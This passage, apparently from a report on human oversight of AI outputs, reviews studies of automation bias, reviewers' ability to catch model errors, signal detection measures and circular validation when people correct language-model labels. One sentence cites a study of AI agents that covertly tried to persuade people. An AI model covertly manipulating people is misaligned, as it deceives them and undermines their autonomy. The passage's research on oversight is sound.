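The tool's false alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 cancer-free cases that the tool had marked as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without. The tool attached a suspicion score to each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers.

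Other recent results vary with the reader's experience and the task. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI wrongly marked a bulge, inexperienced readers rated 23% as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. In a Milan study summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice on mammograms in about a third of cases.

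These figures don't show that radiologists do worse with AI overall. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced a study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer. The experiments on wrong advice include far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. If a tool missed one cancer in ten, a 32-point loss in sensitivity on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. A four-point gain on the other nine in ten would more than make up for it. But the loss would fall on patients whose cancers the tool had missed, the same patients a second reader is meant to protect.

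### When the pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23).

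When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). On average, pairing them led to a loss in performance on tasks with a fixed set of options, such as sorting cases into categories.

One of the experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and the same AI accuracy for different tasks.

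| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Classifying bird images** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. A rough calculation fits this, assuming that the person's and the AI's errors were independent and that the final answer was always either the person's or the AI's. By this estimate, when only one of the two was right, people chose the right one about 86% of the time for birds and 60% for hotel reviews. Always following the AI would have been right in 69% of those hotel review cases.

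When a person working with an AI scores lower than the AI alone, that counts against the idea that people mainly follow AI too much. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer scores exactly as well as the AI. The pair can score lower only if the person changes more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

The average is less settled than the pattern behind it, because the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) restricted their search to generative AI and had AI agents find the papers and extract the results. Their October 2026 data cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone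 and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so extraction errors are possible, but both analyses found effects in the same directions using largely separate bodies of research.

Human-AI pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. This is a correlation across experiments, so it doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results. Reviewers who confirm or change a finished label usually don't divide the work with the AI in this way.

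### Counting changed minds

Agreement with a model can be high before anyone sees its output, as it was for 64% of the water company's complaints. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), therefore compare three things: a clinician's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Four of them show most clearly how someone handles advice:

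| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | What the clinician did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Accepted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Resisted right advice |

They measure automation bias with an odds ratio that compares accepting wrong advice with resisting it. A second odds ratio, for what they call self-anchoring bias, compares resisting right advice with accepting it. A value above 1 on either means the harmful response was more common.

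The team applied these measures to four medical studies with more than 15,000 decisions. They report 330 clinicians, but the four groups they describe add up to 314.

| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with AI | Switched to the AI's answer | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knee MRI** | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| **Heart traces (ECG)** | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
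| **Spine X-rays** | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| **Endoscopy** | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.21 | 1.90 |

The knee and spine studies had almost the same agreement rate, but clinicians switched to the AI's answer six times as often in the spine study. In all four studies, clinicians resisted wrong advice more often than they accepted it. The radiologists reading knee scans resisted nearly all advice, whether it was right or wrong.

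Campagner and colleagues propose an information campaign to make those radiologists more aware of what the technology can do, but that may not help much. The radiologists were right 79% of the time alone, and the AI was right 80% of the time. With independent errors, the AI would be right in about 51% of their disagreements, so keeping their own answer barely reduced their accuracy on average. To improve much, they would have had to recognise which advice was good. For the heart traces, clinicians were right 56% of the time and the AI 70%. By the same calculation, the AI would be right in 65% of disagreements, so those clinicians had much more reason to accept its answer.

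The *influence index* measures how far the advice moved people, as the rise in agreement with the AI between the first judgement and the final decision, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.27 for the spine X-rays and zero for the knee scans. It counts moves towards wrong advice as well as right, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. The team's measure of *appropriate influence* is meant to combine the two and was negative in three of the four studies, but it is hard to interpret. When both the clinician and the AI were right from the start, it counts the case as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence rose, and a clinician who was already certain could not become more confident.

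All these measures require the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the output, and recording it may make people more reluctant to change their minds. Consult's records don't include this first judgement, so they can show how often reviewers changed a theme, but not how often reviewers would have chosen the same theme without seeing the output.

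## Which errors do reviewers catch, and which do they miss?

Reviewers can reduce undercorrection just by objecting more often, or overcorrection by objecting less often, so neither figure alone measures how well they find errors.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to distinguish a reviewer's skill from their readiness to object. Psychologists use the theory to study judgements based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a face is familiar. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. *Response bias* is how readily they report an error, given how strong the evidence of one seems.

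Response bias works like a threshold. Each output seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree, and the reviewer objects when that impression is strong enough to pass the threshold. The impression is stronger on average for wrong outputs, but some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Raising the threshold therefore leads to fewer needless changes but more missed errors, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires greater sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

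In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who rejects the same share of each has a d′ of 0, however many outputs they reject. Calculating d′ requires reference labels, so an agency can't do it from a log of overrides alone.

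### A review that adds errors

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 of the water company's complaints and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects 30 of the errors (60%), but also changes 38 of the 950 right answers (4%) to wrong ones. That leaves 58 errors, 20 missed and 38 new, which is eight more than before the review.

This reviewer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as the reviewer who catches 84% does. Both have a d′ of 2, calculated here as z(60%) − z(4%) = 0.25 + 1.75. But right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of overcorrection introduces many errors. The review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer rejects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate of right ones, and here the ratio is 15. If the model had made 100 errors in 1,000 answers, the same reviewer would have caught 60 and spoiled 36 right answers, leaving 76 errors.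 With a model that is wrong 6.25% of the time, this reviewer would leave the number of errors unchanged.

The same skill gives very different results at different thresholds:

| The reviewer objects | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On slight suspicion** | 42 | 152 | 160 |
| **On moderate evidence** | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| **Only on strong evidence** | 16 | 6 | 40 |

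The bottom row is the best result a reviewer with a d′ of 2 can get if a missed error and a needless change are equally bad. The reviewer still misses about two thirds of the errors. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a needless change, the top row becomes the best choice, even though the reviewer spoils 152 correct answers. That ratio might be reasonable for complaints about possible contamination, but reviewers can't know it unless the company tells them.

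*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI system's recommendation, such as a suspect in an investigation, changes how much evidence the analyst considers sufficient. Two ways of presenting the AI's help could then lead to the same overall accuracy but different kinds of mistakes.

### Why rare errors slip through

Suppose the model improves while the reviewer keeps a d′ of 2 and always uses the threshold that leaves the fewest errors.

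| Model's error rate | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| **5%** | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| **1%** | 10 | 1 | 10% |

This calculation assumes that reviewers stay as alert and careful as before. When errors are rare, an output that looks wrong is more likely to be correct, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence to justify changing it. The reviewer who turned 50 errors into 58 was using a threshold suited to a model that is wrong about 18% of the time. This could happen if a model improved and nobody told the reviewers.

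Real reviewers may also stop looking for errors. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people searched images for target letters while a mock model drew boxes around the letters it had supposedly found. As the model's accuracy rose, people did better overall and answered faster, but they became more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter. When the model was poor, people who overestimated it overlooked many more of the targets it had missed than people who recognised that it was poor and searched the whole image.

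*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking highly accurate output can become more expensive as accuracy improves, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. Higher volume can outweigh the gain in accuracy. If AI triples applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, the agency will make 50% more harmful approvals than before.

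A test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates reviewers' decision whether to look things up. The reviewers were AI models checking drafts written by AI, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The prompt set the time needed for each lookup at three minutes and the time lost to each missed error at ten hours. With those figures, checking every line is worth the time only when the stated error rate is above 4.5%. When the prompt gave a rate of 2%, three in four reviews checked nothing. In one of the experiments, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the errors missed in that experiment came from not looking.

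### Errors that require a rule

Reviewers who do check an output still need to know what would make it wrong. To test this, Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of error in an emissions experiment, published in Harvard Data Science Review in 2026. They modelled the errors on mistakes language models had made when extracting figures from company reports. The 2,784 participants were online workers in the United States.

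| What was wrong with the figure "according to the AI" | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| **It was misspelt, for example with two digits confused** | 82% |
| **It came from the wrong cell, for another year or another type of emissions** | about 77% |
| **It broke a rule about which figures count** | 31% |

Reviewers can catch a misspelling just by comparing two numbers. That comparison may not reveal a figure that breaks a rule, because the AI's figure may match the one in the table, in the right row and column. The reviewer has to notice, for instance, that the figure covers only part of the company or is a percentage when the task calls for tonnes. Although the rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, 69% of people accepted the rule-breaking figure.

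People also rejected a correct answer because they lacked the knowledge to recognise it. The AI's figure for BlackBerry's report was right, but only 21% of people judged it correctly, which required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. If people had simply been reluctant to object, they would have accepted the figure. Together, this mistake and the missed rule error suggest that people had low sensitivity, meaning they struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. Changing their threshold for objecting can't fix that.

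The exact percentages are uncertain because each kind of error is represented by very few examples. Beck and colleagues also say that online workers were unlikely to have the knowledge that BlackBerry's table required. Still, errors in categories differ in the same way. A reviewer can easily see that a complaint about a bill does not belong under leaks and repairs, but must know how the company defines staff to judge whether a complaint about a contractor belongs under staff conduct.

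People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, so time spent would not have helped anyone locate the errors. Confidence is no better a guide, at least in work with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a defect without any visible failure. They were often highly confident while missing these defects, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

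### Effort, attitudes and pay

Beck and colleagues randomly required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer figures and left more errors uncorrected, which Beck and colleagues present as a warning against making corrections laborious. But the group also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for participants who only had to mark a figure as incorrect. The difference in accuracy disappeared after adjusting for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

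The extra work of finding the correct value seems to have made reviewers less willing to object. It may also have led some to discover that the AI's figure was right, though the experiment can't show this. Whether to require corrections depends on which mistakes matter more. An organisation worried mainly about missing errors should make them easy to flag. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another supply corrections, so that rejecting an output takes the reviewer no more effort than accepting it.

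Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical participants caught more errors than those who viewed AI favourably and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more right answers to wrong ones.

Sceptics were more accurate in this experiment, but they may not make better reviewers everywhere, because four of the seven figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects an extra 10% of all outputs, whether right or wrong. With four wrong figures and three right ones, the sceptic gains an average of 0.4 correct judgements and loses 0.3. With 50 wrong outputs and 950 right ones, the same habit gains five and loses 95. Sceptics may be more sensitive to errors, but their higher accuracy here doesn't establish that.

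Offering a bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Half the participants could earn £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. More money also won't help someone who doesn't understand the accounting rule. Early impressions had little effect either, since people judged the last seven figures about equally well whether the first three had all been right or all wrong. However, the task had only ten tables, so it could not show what happens to attention over a working day.

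### The same grade with a different label

A reviewer can also recognise an error and correct only part of it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because each teacher saw work that deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers also randomly told each teacher that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system.

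Each exercise had five answers, and a list marked each one correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade before entering their own. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away.

| Average distance from the fair grade, in points | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
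| **Grade too harsh (5 instead of 8)** | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| **Grade too generous (5 instead of 2)** | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The AI label made teachers less willing to raise a harsh grade. The averages differ by 0.2 points, or by 0.3 points after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The adjusted difference is 22% of the distance under the human label. For generous grades, the label had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

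The label's effect is small compared with the errors that teachers left uncorrected under either label. On average, their grades still had about half of the original three-point error when the original grade was too harsh, and 60% or more when it was too generous. The largest remaining errors were therefore overly generous grades, under both labels. Teachers may be reluctant to give anyone a 2.

Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment mostly measures deference and provides little evidence about detection, because the list made the fair grade easy to infer. In signal detection terms, the label changed how readily teachers acted on the same evidence. No teacher saw a correct grade, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label would also have discouraged teachers from changing correct grades.

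The researchers attribute 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability, arguing that teachers thought the AI more competent when it was harsh. But teachers rated the human grader as more able in both the harsh and the generous conditions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings only after entering their own grade.

The label's effect on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These differences between groups are uncertain because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Still, they give no reason to assume that people who are enthusiastic about technology are better at checking it, and Beck and colleagues' results on attitudes are consistent with this.

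### Reviewers who knew that the system could discriminate

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether a warning about a biased system would help. They recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

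Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality among its inputs, or from a "fair" AI, which did not. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so someone using the generic AI could see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

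Professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the grades were two points apart, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed whom they favoured. Without AI, professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

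Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low adherence as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits how often people ignored the grades. But effective oversight would require people to ignore the discriminatory grades more than the fair ones, and they didn't, so they could reject much of the advice and still take on its bias.

Professionals who followed the generic AI may still have noticed the bias. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by following either system every time, so resisting the generic one could cost them money. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The warning described the bias but included no instruction to counteract it.

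### A pattern across cases

Outside an experiment, reviewers often get no such warning and may have to discover the bias from the cases themselves. Suppose men and women who apply to a lender are equally likely to repay, but a model approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. A reviewer who sees ten applications from each group in a day will see, on average, six men and five women approved. Samples this small vary so much by chance that on about two days in five, the model will approve at least as many women as men.

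The gap would reach twice its standard error, the amount it typically varies by chance, only after about 200 applications from each group. Across all 1,000 applications, it would be more than three times that error. A reviewer working at a slow pace would need months to see that many files, and would have to keep a count by gender that the screen probably doesn't display. If several reviewers shared the files, each would see only part of the pattern.

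Reading a single file more carefully wouldn't reveal that a model treats women unfairly. A refused woman may have a modest income and a short credit history, which are ordinary grounds for refusal. The sign of unfairness is that the model approves men with similar files more often, and a reviewer can't see that from her file alone. With only one file, the reviewer's sensitivity to this kind of error may be close to zero, so lowering the threshold for objecting would only produce more objections to sound decisions. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something to monitor across many decisions.

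Langer and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has all the decisions still needs a standard of fairness. One standard requires equal approval rates for men and women, and another requires equal approval rates for men and women who would repay. The example assumes that men and women are equally likely to repay, so the lender's model fails both standards. If repayment rates differed between the groups, a model could meet one standard and fail the other, and two reviewers with the same figures could disagree about whether there was an error.

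An analyst with a standard and the month's totals could find the lender's gap in minutes. The totals would show that the model approved 50 fewer women than men, but not which of the 250 refused women it should have approved.

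## What happens when people review labels assigned by a language model?

Producing reference labels by hand is slow, so many teams now have a language model label the texts and ask people to correct its labels. Teams often use the corrected labels both as data for analysis and as the standard for judging the model that drafted them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of AI agents that covertly tried to persuade people, is a recent example. A language model labelled cognitive biases in 400 examples, and two annotators marked the labels they thought were wrong. The researchers then measured how well the model's labels agreed with each annotator's corrected version.

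### Four policy experts

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with only four policy experts, who analysed transcripts of hour-long interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first drew up a list of topics and then assigned them to paragraphs in the transcripts.

Two of the experts started with 22 topics that GPT-4 had proposed and transcripts it had already labelled. They mostly merged or deleted its topics and agreed on a list of 12. The other two worked without GPT-4's topics or labels and agreed on 27 topics, many of them specific to the interviews they had read.

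The difference between the final lists, 12 topics with GPT-4's list and 27 without it, exaggerates how much that list changed each expert's work. Individually, the assisted experts listed 14 and 12 topics, and the unassisted experts listed 14 and 21. The unassisted pair had eight topics in common and kept everything (14 + 21 − 8 = 27), while the assisted pair had 20 different topics between them and cut those to 12. With only two people in each group, differences in temperament or in the interviews they read could explain much of the gap.

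The topics GPT-4 missed are firmer evidence. All four experts finally settled on 20 topics, five of which had no equivalent in GPT-4's list: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of the five were rare, but the experts insisted on keeping policing and surveillance even though it covered only 6% of the first set of transcripts. These are missing groups, like the water company's missing group for water quality. Consult's policy teams, like the assisted pair, start from themes that software has proposed. To learn what the software left out, a team could have a few people list themes from a sample of answers before they see the software's list.

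In the second stage, the experts applied the 20 topics to four new transcripts of about 44 paragraphs each. For each transcript, one expert corrected GPT-4's labels and another worked without them. Each expert did both, on different transcripts. Excluding one expert whose work was interrupted, the experts covered 225 words a minute with GPT-4's labels and 96 without them.

Choi and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of expert labels. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels that the expert also applied, and *recall* is the share of the expert's labels that the model also applied.

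| GPT-4's labels compared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts who had not seen them** | 44.0% | 57.7% |
| **Experts who had seen them** | 71.4% | 79.5% |

GPT-4's labels are the same in both rows. Its precision appears higher in the second row because its suggestions influenced the labels used to test it.

### How review can make a model look better

*Circular validation* means testing a model against labels that its own output has shaped. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term for one AI system checking another, but a person who approves a model's labels too readily creates the same problem.

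Suppose a model mislabels 150 of the water company's 1,000 complaints. A reviewer corrects 50 of the errors, misses the other 100 and changes no right answers. If the company treats the reviewed labels as correct, the model seems to have made 50 errors, so it looks 95% accurate when it is really 85% accurate. In general:

apparent error rate = (true error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of right outputs × overcorrection)

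This model would appear 86% accurate if a reviewer caught 140 of the errors, and perfect if the reviewer approved everything. An accuracy of 95% measured this way could therefore come from a good model or a lax reviewer.

Counting a reviewer's changes does not show whether the model's output influenced the reviewer's judgment. In *ROBoto2* (2025), experts could correct any part of a language model's assessment of the risk of bias in clinical trials. The researchers could count these changes, but they acknowledge that seeing the output may have influenced the experts' answers.

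### Did the suggestions make the experts worse?

Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts anchored on GPT-4's labels, since the suggestions were the only difference between the two conditions. The comparison is good evidence that the suggestions changed what the experts wrote, but it doesn't show that they made the experts' work less accurate. GPT-4 may have pointed out topics that a person keeping 20 definitions in mind would otherwise have missed. If so, 71% is closer to GPT-4's real precision, and the 44% is partly due to topics the unassisted experts missed.

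In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a language model correctly identified examples that people had overlooked while labelling more than 10,000 texts. One was an Italian remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which people had failed to label as vegetarian. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment by Rehbein and others in which automatic labels improved people's work, as measured against a gold standard. However, *Modernizing Ground Truth* cites evidence that a language model's suggestions can lower people's accuracy when the model is wrong. Both effects could occur in the same set of texts.

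Choi and colleagues can't tell which effect was larger because they had no third set of labels. The most direct test would be to ask other experts to judge every label on which the assisted and unassisted experts differed, without telling them its source. If they mostly sided with the assisted experts, the suggestions had improved the work. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which a judge sees labels from a person and a language model in random order, with the sources hidden.

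It would also help to have a second expert label each transcript without assistance, to show how much experts differ anyway. If two experts working alone matched each other no better than GPT-4 matched them, its 44% would look respectable. Adding deliberately wrong suggestions would show how often experts approve a label they would not have chosen themselves.

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) report a follow-up with six analysts and school improvement plans from Missouri in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*. The analysts agreed with the model 55% of the time without seeing its labels and 73% of the time when they saw them. Agreement was still 71% when the labels came with an explicit warning about anchoring. Reviewing the model's suggestions didn't save a significant amount of time.

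The analysts also agreed more with one another when they had the suggestions. Their average kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. People who start from the same suggestions tend to agree even when the suggestions are wrong, so this rise doesn't show that the labels were more reliable, although researchers usually treat agreement as a sign of reliability.

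Akter and colleagues found no significant change in how often analysts identified each topic, and they infer that the analysts did not significantly over-rely on the model. The sample is too small to be confident of that. Unassisted analysts found "academic assessments" in about 20% of passages, and a change of 13 percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected. The totals can also stay the same when analysts assign a topic to different passages.

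### A larger experiment with online workers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers (350 according to the abstract of the conference version), who made over 7,000 annotations. The main set of quotations came from group conversations in New York about vaccination and community resources during the pandemic. Community workers had already defined 20 labels for them. Unlike the emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment, these quotations can often be labelled in more than one defensible way. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

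One group saw only the quotations. A second group also saw a list of tags written by GPT-4, headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the screen. The team repeated the test of the list headed "Suggested tags" with suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1, and with 200 quotations from conversations in Boston.

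Suggestions slowed workers down, though the team had predicted they would save time. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per New York quotation without suggestions, 78 or 79 seconds with a list, and 66 seconds with highlighted labels. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. Experts reading hour-long transcripts may have more to gain than workers reading a few sentences. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts extracting details of events from the news adopted the AI's answers 60% of the time and worked 25% faster.

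In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, assisted workers felt more confident than unassisted workers and believed they understood the community better, but they did no better or worse on simple comprehension questions.

GPT-4's suggestions strongly affected the workers' labels. A majority of workers agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when unassisted and with 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions. All five workers agreed with 8% of its labels when unassisted and with 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

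Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to test the models, as a developer might. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Labels used as the standard | F1 for GPT-4 | F1 for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Unassisted workers** | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| **Workers who saw that model's labels** | 0.79 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels would have been a poor substitute for those of unassisted workers. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.44 against the workers' labels.

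### A changed finding

The suggestions could also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. Unassisted workers found "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 quotations, making it the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination. Workers with GPT-4's list found it in 19, tying it for second. An official reading the second count might decide to publish more statistics about vaccines.

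Schroeder and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may be applying a different concept from the one people have in mind. But the unassisted count could also be too low, partly because of the majority vote. Suppose 20 quotations mention data, and each worker has a 40% chance of noticing each mention. At least three of the five workers will notice only about six of them. If an accurate suggestion raises each worker's chance to 80%, about 19 will pass the vote. A jump from 4 to 19 could therefore come from better labelling or from workers accepting a looser definition, and only independent labels for those quotations could show which.

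In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), the same people labeled social media comments about housing, first alone and then by correcting a language model's labels. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels did not shift similarly, so the comments themselves probably don't explain the change.

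In other tasks, suggestions did less to narrow people's answers. Belcavello and colleagues studied five annotators who recorded the kind of scene that each word in a sentence evokes, such as buying or moving. When the annotators corrected machine labels, their answers covered a wider variety of scenes than when they worked unassisted. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo tested 18 people labelling video with suggestions from an image model. They worked 23% faster and more consistently, and their labels did not shift far from the human consensus. The suggestions seem mainly to have standardised where people marked the start and end of an event.

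Choi's and Schroeder's teams both used versions of GPT-4 from late 2023 or early 2024. A 2026 model would probably make fewer errors, so uncritical approval could inflate its score less. If a model is wrong on 2% of texts, such approval can raise its score by at most two percentage points. But "basing decisions on data" appeared in only 2% of the unassisted labels, so a model could be 98% accurate overall and still get such a rare label badly wrong.

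### Approved labels in later tests

Developers test search engines using judgements of which documents are relevant to a query, and they increasingly use language models instead of people to make these judgements. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) warns of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which tired assessors passively approve the model's judgements. The test then still mostly measures agreement with the model, even though a person has approved every judgement.

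The distortion grows if the search engine uses the same model. Dietz and colleagues showed this with 60 search systems and Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge relevance. When they compared the systems two at a time, Umbrela's judgements and those of human assessors ranked the two systems differently in 8% of pairs. The team then used Umbrela to reorder each system's results. This improved the results according to the human judgements, but the share of pairs ranked differently rose to 18%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's judgements but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human ones. No reviewer corrected Umbrela's judgements in this test, so it shows how large the distortion can get when review changes nothing.

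Errors can also carry over into the model's later work. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that teams often give a reviewer's corrections back to the model as examples. If the reviewer approved a wrong label, the model learns from it as though it were right.

Dietz and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers are paying attention by planting wrong labels and rewarding people who catch them. This directly measures how often reviewers miss planted errors, but it may not predict how often they miss real ones, because a randomly changed label is probably easier to spot than a plausible mistake.

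### A sample labelled without the model

A better remedy is to set aside a random sample and have people label it without seeing the model's output. An organisation can use these labels to test both the model and the reviewed labels. At least two people should label each text, so the organisation can also measure how often they disagree.

A sample that people score without seeing the model's scores can also provide evidence that those scores are reliable. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored a sample of participants' work this way, and a language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The model's scores could not have influenced theirs, so circular validation can't explain the agreement.

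*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) advises researchers to check not just overall accuracy but also the errors in each category and how they distort the later analysis. This takes a lot of human labelling when a category is rare. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) describes a sample of 500 Bengali social media texts that people labelled independently of a language model. For a model that is right about 85% of the time, a simple random sample of 500 gives its accuracy to within about three percentage points. But a category that applies to 2% of texts would appear only about ten times in that sample. If the model found eight of the ten, its true recall could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Adding texts that the model put in the rare category would show how many don't belong there, but it wouldn't reveal the ones the model missed, which are scattered among the rest of the texts.

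Having five people label 500 short quotations would take about 38 hours at the pace of Schroeder's unassisted workers. Long documents are much more expensive to analyze. Akter and colleagues estimate that human analysis costs roughly $48 per document per analyst, so having two analysts work on 500 documents would cost about $48,000.

Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, first had two annotators correct a model's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities in 40 Polish texts. When the annotators worked without the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to correcting the model's labels for another 160 texts. Each annotator agreed with the model slightly more (0.82 and 0.80) than with the other annotator (0.79). This could be because the model was good or because its labels swayed both annotators. If the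 annotators had labelled a quarter of the 200 texts unassisted and reviewed the model's labels for the rest, the team would have had an independent check, and the work would have taken only about an eighth longer than reviewing all 200.

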